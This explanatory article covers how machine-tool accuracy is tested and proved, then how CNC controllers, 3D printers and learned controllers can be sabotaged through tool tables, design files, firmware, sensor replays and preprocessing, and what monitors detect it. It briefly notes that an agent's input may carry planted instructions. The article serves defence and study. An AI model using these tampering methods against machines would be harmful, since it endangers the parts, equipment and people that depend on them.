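It matters which result a brochure quotes, because circular deviation measures only roundness. The 50-millimetre circle that shrank by 10 µm would have a circular deviation of zero. *Improving the Contouring Accuracy of a HSC Linear Motor Milling Machine* (Pandilov, Durakbasa and Dukovski, 2011) reports a test in which a machine traced a circle of 10 millimetres radius at 5 metres a minute, with feedforward switched on. At the lowest gain tested, the circular deviation was only 3.4 µm, but the radius was up to 36 µm too small.

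A shop can also cut a test piece and measure it. Renishaw describes the one in another standard, ISO 10791-7, which combines a circle, a diamond and a square with sloping faces and a set of holes. The largest of its three sizes is 320 millimetres across and has 31 tolerances. For example, the circle must be round within 20 µm, the sides of the square straight within 15 µm, and the corner holes within 50 µm of their correct positions. Each corner hole has a wider section that the tool approaches from the opposite direction, so that backlash shows up as two circles with different centres.

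The test piece reflects errors that a ballbar can't detect, such as bending under load, worn spindle bearings and tools that sit differently after each change. But cutting one is slower and more expensive, and the result is harder to interpret. Gull advises against judging contouring accuracy by a cutting test alone, because the result also depends on the material, the coolant, tool wear and any programming mistakes.

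### What the tests leave out

The 1996 standard requires the machine to run without a workpiece. If the room's temperature can be controlled, it should be 20 degrees, and the machine should have stood there long enough for its temperature to settle, preferably overnight. A warm-up follows if the manufacturer specifies one or the two sides agree on it. The test report must give the diameter, the feed, the direction and the test's location on the table.

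These conditions make results comparable but limit what each result covers. The machine in the servo example would have an error of 10 µm at 2 metres a minute and 40 µm at 4. Heidenhain ran circles of 10 millimetres radius at 2, 4 and 6 metres a minute on a machine with motor encoders, and the deviations grew markedly with the feed rate. It also tested a machine without linear encoders when new and again a year later, and found that the reversal error of the X axis had increased significantly.

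Gull says a no-load test closely resembles real machining but leaves out cutting forces, tool wear and the heat of a turning spindle. People usually accepted the test's result as the best contouring accuracy obtainable, so it is a poor guide to how inaccurate a cut could be. Aldermaston inspected each machine at the maker's works and again after installation, because experience had shown that the calibration could change on delivery and usually changed again as the machine settled.

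Ballbar measurements have errors too. Gull reports that heat from the hands during setup could add up to 10 µm to the measurement uncertainty, about as much as the whole error of Pandilov's mill at its best gain. Careful handling greatly reduces this effect.

Aldermaston measured a contouring accuracy of ±94 nanometres for one ultra-precision lathe. The figure applies to the speed of the test, in which the probe moved at a tenth of a millimetre a second and took well over an hour to go once round a ring 150 millimetres across.

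A shop can learn a lot from a few circles and a test piece, because a mill's errors have a small number of physical causes and most of them change gradually with speed, load and temperature. A machine that is accurate at 2 metres a minute will probably be nearly as accurate at 2.1. This is a good inference from experience, supported by an understanding of the machine, but nobody has derived the 20 µm from the program and the controller.

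### Proving a tolerance

A mill's tolerance is usually measured rather than guaranteed by its design. In *Contouring Error Bounded Control for Biaxial Systems with Structural Flexibility*, Yuan and Chai (2026) write that existing contouring control methods try to make the error small but don't formally guarantee that it stays below a given bound. That is a little too sweeping, since Yuan and other colleagues had been publishing controllers with bounded errors since 2019. Yuan and Chai's more careful claim is that no earlier method gives such a guarantee for machines whose structure flexes differently at different positions and whose motors respond with a delay.

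They start from a short lemma. Let εx and εy be the largest errors that the tool can ever have in X and in Y, compared with where it should be at that moment. Then

contour error ≤ εx + εy

The point where the tool should be now lies on the path, so the tool is at least as close to the path as it is to that point. The straight-line distance to that point is the long side of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are the errors of the two axes, so it is never more than the sum of those errors. This holds for a path of any shape, so a bound on the error of each axis gives a bound on the contour error for every path.

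The lemma gives a valid but loose upper limit on contour error because it counts all lag as sideways error. On the 45-degree line, each axis lagged by 0.707 millimetres, so the lemma allows a contour error of 1.41 millimetres, although the actual error was zero.

To bound the axis errors, Yuan and Chai have to account for momentum, because an axis can be within its error limit but moving away so fast that no permitted motor current can stop it in time. They therefore compute a smaller set of safe situations, each combining a state of the machine with a state of the reference, the moving target that the tool has to follow. They start with all the situations that respect the limits, then remove any from which no permitted current is guaranteed to keep the machine in the set at the next step, whatever the disturbance and whatever the reference does within its own limits. They repeat this until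 the set has almost stopped shrinking.

The result is a *robust control invariant set*. If the machine starts inside it, there is always a permitted current that keeps it inside. Researchers use related sets to prove bounds for some learned controllers.

While the machine runs, the controller sets its currents by model predictive control. Every 2 milliseconds, it solves a small optimisation problem to find currents that keep the predicted error and effort small over the next two steps while keeping the machine inside the set. The set determines the bound, and the weights in the optimisation affect only how smoothly the machine moves within the set.

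The proof needs several assumptions:

- The machine starts inside the set.
- The reference respects limits on speed and acceleration.
- Every disturbance, including friction and anything wrong with the model, stays within a range fixed in advance.
- The crossbeam that carries the cutting head rotates only slightly, which the controller enforces as a further limit.
- The delay is known.

The published proof covers only the X axis, treating the Y axis as similar, although the Y controller, unlike the X controller, has to switch between several models as the head moves along the beam. The theorem also applies to exact solutions of the optimisation problem, whereas the software stops after at most 25 rounds of approximation.

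Yuan and Chai designed the controller for a commercial laser cutter with travel of 1.5 by 3 metres. They tested it on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which runs real components with a simulation of the rest of the machine. The rig had two electric motors set back to back. One represented the motor that moves the cutting head, and the other applied a load to make the first respond as the head motor does on the laser cutter. A computer simulated the beam and its two drives.

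The task was to follow a circle of 80 millimetres radius and a straight line at up to 6 metres a minute. Yuan and Chai set the contour error bound at 4 millimetres, 5% of the radius, and allowed each axis 2 millimetres of error. On the X axis, they reserved 0.5 millimetres for possible rotation of the beam, which left 1.5 for the X controller. The largest contour errors with the two sets of weights they tried were 1.65 and 1.62 millimetres, well within the bound.

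That 4 mm bound is 200 times the 20 µm roundness tolerance for the circle on the ISO test piece. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a large, flexible machine at high speed is a harder case than a stiff mill, but a 4 mm bound still can't show that a machine meets a 20 µm tolerance. The proof also covers only the motion of the machine as modelled. It could include heat as a disturbance only if someone had found a limit for it, and the position of the head is calculated from the motor positions and the beam angle rather than measured directly.

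Yuan and Chai obtained the model's parameters by driving the motors of the real laser cutter with a varying current and recording the response. The laser cutter has no sensor for the position of its cutting head, so they calculated the contour errors they report from the rig. They acknowledge that the only way to judge the contour on the laser cutter itself is to inspect the finished part.

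## When a mill obeys its program and cuts the wrong part

If someone changes the numbers a mill's controller uses to calculate its commands, the axes follow the new commands as closely as the old ones, so the following error stays small. Security researchers have done this on commercial CNC controllers by changing stored data without changing the program. Others did it on a 3D printer by changing the design file used to generate the program.

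### A correct program with a wrong tool length

In a study published in 2022, the security company Trend Micro and Celada, an Italian machine-tool dealer, tested controllers from Haas, Okuma, Heidenhain and Fanuc. They used simulators and real machines, according to Trend Micro's *Uncovering Security Blind Spots in CNC Machines*. Trend Micro's *Industry 4.0* describes how, for Haas, they looked for weaknesses on a simulator and then confirmed them on an installed machine.

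They found 18 attacks in five classes: compromise (running their own code on the controller), damage, denial of service, hijacking and data theft. Fifteen attacks worked on the Haas controller, 15 on Heidenhain's, 14 on Okuma's and 10 on Fanuc's. Only six worked on all four. Three of those six changed the stored geometry of a tool, one to damage the machine, one to stop production and one to spoil the part. Rewriting the program worked on only three of the four controllers.

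A wrong tool length changes the depth of a cut because the controller calculates

spindle height = programmed tip height + stored tool length

Controllers also store a "wear" value, which corrects for gradual changes in a tool's shape with use. In one test, the program specified an engraving 5.05 millimetres deep, but after the researchers changed the wear value, the machine engraved to 4.80 millimetres.

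Suppose the tool is 50 millimetres long and the programmed depth is 5.05 millimetres. The spindle should stop 44.95 millimetres above the surface. If the stored tool length, including wear, is 0.25 millimetres too long, the spindle stops at 45.20 millimetres and the cut is only 4.80 millimetres deep. The encoder reads 45.20, as commanded, and the depth in the program is still correct.

Trend Micro warns that such a small flaw could slip past quality control. An error of a quarter of a millimetre is easy to find with a depth gauge, but a shop that has run the same program for months may check only an occasional part.

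Larger changes are more obvious. With the wear value set to −10 millimetres, the tool, a plastic one fitted for the demonstration, crashed into the workpiece. A wear value greater than the tool's length would make a mill run without touching the workpiece. In a simulated attack, the researchers changed the stored variables that a program uses to calculate its moves, and the program drilled 25 holes instead of two.

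Trend Micro's *CNC Machine Security Risks Part 3* reports that only two of the four vendors supported authentication, a check on who is sending a command, and neither enabled it by default. All four vendors replied to the researchers, and most fixed at least some of the problems. Balduzzi reports in *A Security Analysis of Computer Numerical Control Machines in Industry 4.0* that disclosure took six to nine months and that responsibility shifted from the controller makers to machine makers and integrators.

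The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued two advisories on machine controllers in October 2022. *Haas Controller* rates the weaknesses at up to 9.8 out of 10 for severity, because anyone on the same part of the network could write to the controller without logging in. It lists defective parts among the possible results, but CISA knew of no public exploit. *HEIDENHAIN Controller TNC on HARTFORD Machine* gives a severity rating of 8.1 and warns that an attacker could alter any product made on the production line. Both advisories recommend isolating the machines from other networks.

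Fixes reach machine tools slowly. The machine maker Mazak explains in *What the Cyber Resilience Act means for CNC users* (2026) that even a minor operating system update could change a controller's timing and so affect its accuracy. New weaknesses also keep appearing. On 4 December 2026, Monitum OT's *Heidenhain TNC7 machine control affected by Linux kernel memory flaw* (2026) reported one in another Heidenhain controller.

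The Trend Micro attacks were demonstrations, but criminals do tamper with industrial controllers. *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (The Hacker News, November 2026) reported that hackers had targeted hundreds of European supermarkets, manipulating refrigeration controllers to spoil food.

### A faithful print of an altered propeller

Most desktop 3D printers also run on G-code. A program called a slicer divides the design into thin layers and writes the movements for each one. In *dr0wned* (2016), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues tested whether an attacker could destroy a drone by altering only the design of a part.

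In one experiment, researchers imagined a victim who prints replacement propellers at home, using a PC that also handles email and web browsing. They broke into the PC and replaced the propeller's design file with one that had small gaps inside the part. The slicer then correctly converted the altered design into G-code, and the printer followed that G-code correctly.

The altered propeller looked normal from the outside and still fitted the drone. On the bench, a propeller from the original design ran at more than 15,000 revolutions a minute for over five minutes, while an altered one broke after about ten seconds, at 10,457. The researchers then flew the drone with four propellers from the original design for more than five minutes without trouble. With one altered propeller among the four, the drone flew for 1 minute 43 seconds. It completed three rapid climbs, and the altered propeller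 broke apart on the fourth. The fall destroyed a motor and the camera and cracked the casing.

Neither a quick look nor a one-minute test flight would have revealed the fault. The 2017 version of *dr0wned* calls this kind of sabotage accelerated fatigue, because the part works at first but wears out early. One flight shows that the whole chain of sabotage is possible, but not how reliably the method works.

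Other checks might have found the gaps. Belikovetsky and colleagues note that internal defects change a part's weight and balance, and that makers of functional parts usually finish with a non-destructive test such as an ultrasonic scan. Few people with a desktop printer own an ultrasonic scanner. Comparing the design file with the designer's original would have been the easiest check.

### Trusting the program, the parameters and the firmware

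The propeller failed because the design was wrong before anyone wrote the G-code. The engraving came out too shallow because the controller combined correct G-code with a wrong stored number. *An End-to-End Framework for Verifying and Validating Manufacturing Design Integrity* (Jablonski, Everett and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes protecting the whole chain, from the design and its translation into G-code, through transfer to the machine and execution, to the finished shape.

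Digital signatures protect files along this chain. The author of a file uses a secret key to calculate a short code from its contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since. MITRE's *Code Signing* (2019) recommends signing control equipment's programs and firmware, the software built into a device. Kollmorgen's *Firmware Integrity and Trust* describes motion controllers that already accept only signed firmware.

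A digital signature from the propeller's designer would have exposed the swapped file, unless the attackers had also disabled the signature check on the PC they controlled. But a signature shows only where a file came from, so if the attackers had broken into the designer's computer first, the designer might have signed the altered file.

Tool data is harder to protect this way, because operators have to change wear values as tools wear. A controller could reject a wear value of −10 millimetres as implausible, but 0.25 millimetres is harder to tell from an ordinary correction.

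Other tools check a file's content instead of its origin. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) introduces *GlitchFinder*, which can find faults in slicers by comparing the G-code they produce. A sabotaged propeller that was sliced correctly could still pass. *SAMS* (2026) argues for examining the mesh, the geometry file that goes into the slicer, which is the file the dr0wned attackers tampered with. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) checks the program together with the machine's display, since G-code alone doesn't show the machine's state. The display can reveal a wrong setting, but an attacker who has taken over the controller may also control its display.

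All these checks can fail if the firmware doesn't carry out the program. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes an experiment in which altered firmware made a 3D printer produce a pyramid instead of the intended cube. *FLAW3D* (2021) concerns tampering with the bootloader, the small program that installs the firmware. Software has trouble detecting this because the bootloader can alter the firmware, including any defences in it, during installation. A camera or microphone outside the printer might detect the effects, but this would be difficult because the attack changes the flow of plastic and not the movement of the head.

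### Trusting the sensors

An attacker can also falsify the measurements. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back while the machine does something else. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, did this to hide its changes from the operators.

Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025), in *DynaMark*, expose replays by adding a small random nudge to each motor command. The detector calculates what the sensor should read after the nudged command and takes the difference:

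r = measured position − predicted position

The detector raises an alarm when r²/Q exceeds a threshold, where Q is the normal variance of r. If r normally scatters by 2.4 µm, about what the test motor showed on its slower moves, a threshold that gives one false alarm in 200 readings corresponds to an r of about 6.6 µm in either direction. Yesterday's recording contains the response to yesterday's nudges, so it doesn't match today's nudges.

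Aftabi and colleagues tested the method on an emulator of a Siemens CNC controller. The simulated attacker reversed every motor command while the detector received old readings, and the attack would have been undetectable without the nudges. On a physical stepper motor, the detector identified an attack with certainty within five samples.

The nudges slightly disturb the motion, which matters on a machine that must be accurate to a few micrometres. A learned policy therefore keeps them small in normal operation and makes them larger when the detector picks up signs of a problem. The method also needs a good model of how the machine responds to commands.

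### Comparing the motion with the program from outside

An independent monitor has its own sensor and its own record of what should happen. *Security Assessment of an LBP16-Protocol-Based Computer Numerical Control Machine* (Forihat, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system for Fanuc machines, MPI-CNC, that automatically extracts rules from the G-code and checks live machine data against them. For the engraving, such a monitor would also need a trusted copy of the tool table. It could then calculate that the spindle should stop at 44.95 millimetres and detect that the spindle stopped at 45.20.

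A replay attack can still go undetected if the monitor gets its live data from the controller. A separate sensor avoids this but is usually less accurate. Forihat and colleagues cite work that detected attacks on a mill from its sound with 91.1% accuracy, or about one error in 11. In a shop that is rarely attacked, most alarms from such a detector would probably be false. *Security Risks in Machining Process Monitoring* (2026) reconstructs axis positions from a vibration sensor. For simple movements, its error is up to 98% smaller than that of plain integration, but plain integration performs very badly on real machines. The paper presents this as a way to steal designs, but a shop could use the same signal to check its own machine.

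An outside camera can detect that a robot arm is moving incorrectly even when the reported encoder readings look normal. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera above a factory robot arm that repeated an assembly task. Software estimated the arm's six joint angles from each video frame and compared them with the encoder readings. In the attacks, the gripper went between 0.2 and 5 centimetres too low while the detector received encoder readings from a normal cycle. The system detected even the 0.2-centimetre attacks quickly.

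The system could detect a 2-millimetre change even though the camera's angle estimates were off by about 2 degrees on average, which is 17 millimetres at the end of an arm half a metre long. This was possible because the arm followed the same path in every cycle. The researchers recorded ten normal cycles, calculated the average error at each moment and subtracted it. They then looked for departures from the usual pattern.

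The system's threshold allowed false alarms on about 0.5% of normal frames. A cycle had about 634 frames, so an operator would see roughly three false alarms in each normal cycle and would have to look for clusters of alarms. The system also compares the camera with the encoders, not with the program. If an attacker changed the program and left the encoders alone, the camera and encoders would both show the same wrong path. To catch that, a factory would also need to compare the encoders with a trusted copy of the program.

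### The same parts in a learned controller

A learned controller depends on much the same things, although they don't match those of a mill exactly.

| What has to be right | On a mill | In a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| The description of the task | G-code program | An instruction or specification, if there is one |
| The numbers that set the response | Servo gains | Weights |
| The conversion between stored numbers and physical quantities | Tool table and origins | Preprocessing |
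| The software that carries it out | Interpreter and firmware | Runtime, which executes the network's arithmetic |
| The measurements | Encoder readings | Camera images and other sensor inputs |

Developers can sign a file of weights as easily as a G-code program. The signature shows that the weights are the ones they released, but not that those weights produce good behaviour.

Preprocessing can go wrong in the same way as a tool table. Engineers often rescale a measurement before it enters the network, for example by

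input = (joint angle − stored average) / stored spread

If the stored average is 30 degrees and the spread is 10, a joint at 40 degrees gives the network an input of 1. If someone changes the stored average to 32, the same joint gives 0.8, which meant 38 degrees during training. The network then computes the correct action for an arm in a different position. Its weights haven't changed, so their signature is still valid.

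False sensor inputs have a similar effect, and a language-model agent's input may also contain instructions an attacker planted. A faulty runtime can produce the wrong action even if the weights, preprocessing and inputs are all correct.

A learned controller with no expected path is harder to check independently. If a robot has to pick up a cup that is 3 centimetres further left than yesterday, its arm should move differently. A monitor that compared today's movement with yesterday's would raise a false alarm. ViSTR-GP suggests that even conventional robots may need several cameras or richer visual information if their programs rarely repeat.

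A monitor could instead run a trusted copy of the network on the same inputs and compare the two actions. This would detect altered weights or a faulty runtime, but not a false camera image or a mistake the network learned in training, because these would affect both copies. The monitor could also check the result, such as whether the cup is upright on the table, but by then the robot may already have spilled the coffee.

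Some learned controllers have an expected path because a person or an ordinary program supplies it, and the network only helps the machine follow it. A monitor with its own sensor can then measure the machine's deviation from that path in millimetres, as it would on a mill.

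## A neural network that corrects a machine's path

At 2 metres a minute, the simple servo loop described earlier cuts a 50-millimetre circle 10 µm too small. The easy cure is to ask for a circle that is 10 µm too big. If the program calls for a radius of 50.010 millimetres and the tool still trails by 1 millimetre, the tool's own radius is

√(50.010² − 1²) = 50.000 millimetres

Precompensation gives the servo loop a different path to follow without improving the loop itself. For a circle, the lag formula gives the correction. Nobody has such a formula for the letter S traced at speed on a machine with friction, so a neural network has to learn from data how the machine responds.

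Samuel Balula and colleagues at ETH Zürich did this in 2022 on a precision motion stage, a machine that positions an object along two axes to within micrometres. The method became the first part of Balula's doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Trajectory Planning for Precision Motion Systems and Autonomous Robotic Inspection* (2023).

### How the correction works

Let r be the commanded path, a list of positions over time. The stage and its built-in controller turn it into

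actual path = F(r) + noise

F covers everything between the command and the motion, including the servo gains and friction. On a perfect machine, F(r) would equal r. The ETH researchers did not change the built-in controller. They trained a network to approximate F from recorded runs, then had an optimiser search for an r whose predicted result matched the target shape.

The search resembles training, except that the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the path, instead of adjusting the weights using a fixed set of recorded paths.

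The path also needs a speed at every point. Balula's thesis first uses a simple linear model to find the speeds and accelerations that trace the shape in the least time. It then refines the result with a more accurate nonlinear model, the network.

The stage's typical tolerance is 20 µm, but when it repeats the same commands, the results differ by only about 2 µm. The method depends on this repeatability because the network can learn to correct only errors that recur on every run, not random ones.

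Each axis has its own network, which takes 200 inputs from the commanded path and predicts where the axis will go. Each network has eight hidden layers between its input and output.

Training the network once isn't enough, because the optimiser changes the kind of path the machine receives. A corrected path may swing wide before a corner, which an ordinary drawing never does. The optimiser also tends to settle on commands for which the network's prediction is too favourable, because it picks the commands with the best predicted results. The remedy is to run the corrected paths on the stage, add the recordings to the training data, train the network again and compute new corrections, then repeat the process.

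The researchers then tested the method on shapes not in the training data, including letters and an aerofoil, the cross-section of a wing. The corrected paths made the stage more accurate and faster.

A machine normally has to trade speed for accuracy. *Data-driven high-performance motion system optimization in practice* (Rupenyan, Bayanduryan-Levasgani and Khosravi, 2026) measured this trade-off on the same model of stage by having it trace an octagon without any correction. The largest contour error fell as the stage slowed down but levelled off at about 25 µm, so slowing down alone would not have met a 20 µm tolerance on that shape.

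### Tuning the planner instead

Rupenyan and colleagues tuned the settings of their path planner without a neural network. The planner computes the commanded path from a deliberately simple model of the stage, and its settings include how much weight it gives to speed and to accuracy. To test a combination of settings, the stage runs the whole shape while the computer records the time and the errors. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts how untried combinations would perform and how uncertain each prediction is, and the computer uses both to choose the next trial.

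Their better result on the real stage, averaged over 15 runs, was this:

| | Time (s) | Largest contour error (µm) | Average contour error (µm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon sent directly | 2.44 | 32.0 | 9.6 |
| Octagon from the tuned planner | 2.29 | 27.2 | 13.9 |

The largest error fell by 15% and the time by 6%, but the average error rose by almost half. This is usually a good trade for a part with a tolerance, since one point outside the limit is enough to spoil the part. The tuning levelled off after 35 to 40 trials. An expert tuning by hand typically needs 20 to 30, according to the same paper, so the method saves the expert's time more than machine time.

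The simulated results were much better. Tuning the planner alone kept the largest error on an octagon below 9 µm, and tuning the servo gains as well brought it below 3 µm. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the real ones because the simulated runs took about half as long. The planner's model leaves out nonlinear friction and any influence of one axis on the other. The researchers had too little time on the real machine to try the combined tuning there.

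### How much of the mill's guarantee survives

Precompensation keeps the target path as a separate, explicit description of the shape. The corrected path is also a list of positions, so anyone can plot the two together and see what the network changed. If the corrected S has a spike, a person can spot it before the machine moves.

The stage also limits the commands it accepts, whatever software produced them. Rupenyan and colleagues list software limits on position, speed (1.5 metres a second) and acceleration (40 metres per second squared) to prevent accidental damage. They allow some tuning trials to miss the accuracy target because these limits still protect the machine. A badly wrong S can stay well inside all of the limits, so they don't protect the part.

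A command within the limits can also require more than the motors can deliver, which may cause large tracking errors. *Real-Time Reference Shaping for Servo Systems* (2026) proposes a layer between the planner and the motor controller that adjusts such commands while the machine runs. The layer bases its adjustments on the motors' limits, so it could work with a learned planner as easily as with a conventional one.

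After each run, the shop can compare the recorded motion with the target and get a contour error in micrometres, as on a mill. The recording misses the same errors as it would on a mill. If the data come from the stage's own encoders, for example, they don't show that the axes are out of square, so the network can't learn to correct this.

What the shop no longer has is a reliable figure for a new shape before the first run. The actual error can't exceed the sum of three parts:

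error ≤ predicted error + model error + noise

Suppose the optimiser finds a path that the network predicts will be within 3 µm of the target, the network's predictions have never been off by more than 5 µm, and the noise is 2 µm. The sum is 10 µm, which is inside the tolerance. The 3 µm comes from a calculation and the 2 µm from repeated runs, but the 5 µm is only the worst mismatch so far. A shape with tighter curves than any in the training data could produce a mismatch of 15 µm, and the optimiser would still report 3 µm. A certificate, a checked proof about the controlled machine, would need a limit on that mismatch for every path the machine might receive.

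A few test circles are a good guide to how an ordinary mill will cut other curves. They are a less reliable guide when the correction relies on a network with eight hidden layers, especially if an optimiser is searching for the network's most favourable predictions.

A simple check could catch gross failures. If the software rejected any corrected path that strayed more than 50 µm from the target, the network, whatever its weights, could add at most 50 µm to the machine's ordinary error in following a path. This limit is far too loose for a 20 µm tolerance, but it would stop the spike.

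The model can also go out of date. Wear, a heavier load or a warmer room changes F, but the network keeps predicting the motion of the machine it was trained on. If friction has since fallen, the network will correct for friction that is no longer there, and the part may come out worse than with no correction. The shop has to keep measuring the errors and retrain the network when they grow.

### Correcting from one run to the next

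A shop that makes the same part many times can measure the error in each run and adjust the command for the next, so it doesn't have to predict everything in advance. This technique is called iterative learning control. The second method in Balula's thesis applies it to the precision stage by combining approximate models with measurements from each run.

The advantage is that the model can be quite poor. Suppose an axis stops 10 µm short, and the model predicts that each extra micrometre of command will move it 1 µm further. The next command is then 10 µm longer. If the axis really moves only 0.8 µm for each micrometre, it is now 2 µm short, and after another run 0.4 µm. In general,

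next error = (1 − true response / modelled response) × last error

so the error shrinks as long as the true response is less than twice the modelled one. If it were 2.1 times as large, the error would change sign and grow by a tenth on every run.

Al-Ghaili, Qasim and Almubarak (2026), in *Differentiable Iterative Learning Control for Black-Box Position-Commanded Manipulators*, applied this to a six-jointed robot arm whose built-in controller they couldn't access. They fitted a linear model once, by running pairs of slightly altered motions and recording the differences. After each run, an optimiser computes a correction within limits on position, speed, acceleration and how much the command can change between runs. The model predicts only how the correction will change the last measured motion, so prediction errors from earlier runs don't carry over.

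How fast such a method learns depends on settings that engineers usually adjust by hand, such as how strongly to penalise large corrections. Al-Ghaili and colleagues adjusted them automatically between runs. After two updates, the average error of the arm's tip was 76% lower than with the same method with fixed settings, and the error in the joint angles was 79% lower.

A correction learned this way is specific to one motion. Mashhadireza and Sadighi (2025), in *Neural Network-Augmented Iterative Learning Control for Friction Compensation of Motion Control Systems*, used a small neural network to carry some of the correction over to other motions. They first let an actuator learn corrections for 30 motions. Then they trained the network, which had layers of 8, 16 and 8 neurons, to take the commanded position and speed and predict the part of each correction that a linear model couldn't explain,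 which was mostly due to friction.

When the motion changed from 0.6 to 0.7 cycles a second and then to 0.8, the actuator started with a much smaller error and needed fewer runs to settle with the network than without it. But those three motions appear to have been among the 30 used in training, so the test gives little evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar ones. The device was also a single linear actuator with a spring, not a machine tool.

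Mashhadireza and Sadighi argue that the error still settles from run to run as long as the network's output is bounded. A small network with bounded inputs always meets that condition, but the bound may be far larger than the tolerance. The run-to-run learning removes the network's mistakes only on later runs, so it doesn't help if the first part machined has to be right.

An average can also hide the errors that matter most. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (2023) describes a network that helps a conventional controller compensate for friction and the pull of cables in a medical X-ray machine. On a motion outside the training data, but similar to it in top speed and acceleration, the average tracking error was five times smaller than with a purely physical model. The largest error, which occurred just after the machine had been standing still, didn't change.

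### Predicting the heat

Networks can also help to correct errors caused by heat. *Data-Driven Temperature Modelling of Machine Tools by Neural Networks* (Coelho, Hohmann and colleagues, 2025) attributes up to 75% of the total positioning error of CNC machine tools to heat, citing work from 2012 and 2014. *Influences of metalworking fluid on the thermal errors* (Lang, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2022) gives the same percentage for a different quantity, the geometric errors on the finished workpiece. *An Open Dataset for Temperature Modelling in Machine Tools* (Coelho, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) attributes up to 70% of a machine's geometric errors to heat. All three figures are upper limits, so they don't show how much error heat typically causes.

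Most neural networks for this problem predict the thermal error directly, which ties them to one machine and one kind of error. Coelho and colleagues predict temperatures and heat flows instead. A separate module would then calculate how far the machine has bent or expanded, and another would correct the path.

The training data came from a computer simulation of one vertical axis. The dataset paper describes 17 half-hour simulations that record temperatures at 29 points every second, and it gives no measurements from a real machine. The simulation leaves out how friction changes with speed and how steel's properties change with temperature.

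Using 12 of the simulations, the researchers trained networks on 11 and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for all 12. The best type of network predicted temperatures about as well under these new conditions as when it was trained on the first part of the same simulation, but its average squared error for heat flow was 28 times larger. In the three worst cases, the air exchanged heat quickly with the machine and started 20 degrees warmer or colder than it.

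By Heidenhain's figures, a steel screw one metre long grows by about 10 µm for each degree, so a 2-degree error in the predicted temperature would use up a 20 µm tolerance. Coelho and colleagues tested only the temperature predictor, not the modules that would turn its output into a corrected path.

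## Programs written by language models and run by a fixed interpreter

The neural networks in the last section adjusted an existing path. A language model, a neural network that produces text, can write the whole program, and the mill can then run it without the model. The interpreter treats `G1 X40` the same way whoever wrote it, and the servo loop follows the set-points as closely as before. The mill's measured accuracy therefore still holds, but the program may be wrong in new ways.

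### G-code from a plain request

*GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) describes a system that turns a request such as "mill a 40-millimetre square, 1 millimetre deep" into G-code. A language model first extracts details such as the shape, starting point, depth, feed rate and spindle speed. Ordinary software compares these with a checklist and asks the user for anything missing. It then draws the path as a flat picture, and the model writes the program only after the user confirms the picture. The system can also look up passages in G-code and machine manuals and add them to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

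The draft then has to pass a series of fixed checks:

- Every command must be on a list of known codes, which rules out a slip like `G022`.
- No command may follow M30, which ends the program.
- The tool may not make a fast G0 move while it is cutting.
- In a drilling program, the tool may not move sideways below a safe height.
- The path must match the one the user confirmed, within a tolerance.

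If a check fails, the system adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again, up to a set number of times.

The path comparison can catch a mistake that the NIST interpreter accepts, such as a hole at Y 25 instead of Y 20. It uses the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point on either path to the nearest point on the other. Here it would be 5 millimetres, far outside any sensible tolerance.

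But the published algorithm reads only X and Y. If the model writes `Z-10` instead of `Z-1`, the mill cuts the groove ten times too deep, and the distance between the confirmed path and the program's path is still zero. The confirmed path also comes from the model's reading of the request. If the model reads 40 as 45 and the user doesn't notice it in the picture, both paths contain the same error and still match.

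The check on fast moves also has a gap, at least as Abdelaal and colleagues describe it, because it looks for the command `G0` itself. Deleting the `G1` in line N70 of the groove program causes a full-speed plunge, but the check would miss it because that line contains no `G0`.

Abdelaal and colleagues tested four models on six tasks, with five runs each. The tasks were to mill a square, a hexagon, an irregular shape, a circle and a pocket with two islands, and to drill a grid of holes. When the system organised the request into a structured prompt, two small open models, CodeLlama-7B and a version of StarCoder-3B trained further on code that included G-code, succeeded every time, compared with about 80% of the time with unstructured prompts. Adding passages from the manuals to unstructured prompts lowered the success rate of all four models.

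A program counted as successful if it passed the system's own checks. The path comparison ignores Z, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a wrong depth. The researchers viewed the programs in a simulator and don't report cutting any parts. The models are old (the fourth was GPT-3.5), and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes.

### Proving that the tool misses the clamps

GLLM's checks don't account for the clamps that hold the workpiece. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (Lee, 2026) proposes adding a prover that accounts for them. The prover uses separation logic, which computer scientists developed to prove properties of programs that share memory, such as that two parts of a program never use the same piece of it. Lee treats the space inside the machine as memory in which each small cell can belong to only one object at a time.

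The proposed system works like this:

1. Software reads the shapes and positions of the workpiece and clamps from a design file.
2. It enlarges the clamps by a safety margin and puts their coordinates in the model's prompt. The model writes a draft program.
3. A parser divides the workspace into cells and labels each one as tool, stock (the material to be cut), environment (clamps and other fixtures) or empty.
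4. For each move, the parser enlarges the tool by the margin and lists every cell it would pass through.
5. The prover tries to show that none of these cells belongs to a fixture. A G0 move may pass only through empty cells. A G1 move may also pass through stock, and the cells it cuts become empty.
6. If the proof fails, the software finds the smallest box that contains all the conflicting cells. It sends the model this box and the line number, with an instruction to find a way round, and the process starts again from the new draft.

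In symbols, the cells for a move are

cells = path ⊕ tool ⊕ margin

where ⊕ means adding every offset in one set to every position in the other.

Lee (2026), in *Separation Logic for Verifying Physical Collisions of CNC Programs*, works through an example with a row of cells numbered 0 to 10. The stock fills cells 4 to 6, a clamp fills cells 8 and 9, and the tool is one cell wide and starts at 0. `G0 X3` crosses cells 1 to 3, which are empty. `G1 X6` cuts cells 4 to 6. `G0 X9` would then cross cells 7 to 9, but the clamp fills 8 and 9, so the proof fails. The box for the model would be cells 8 to 9.

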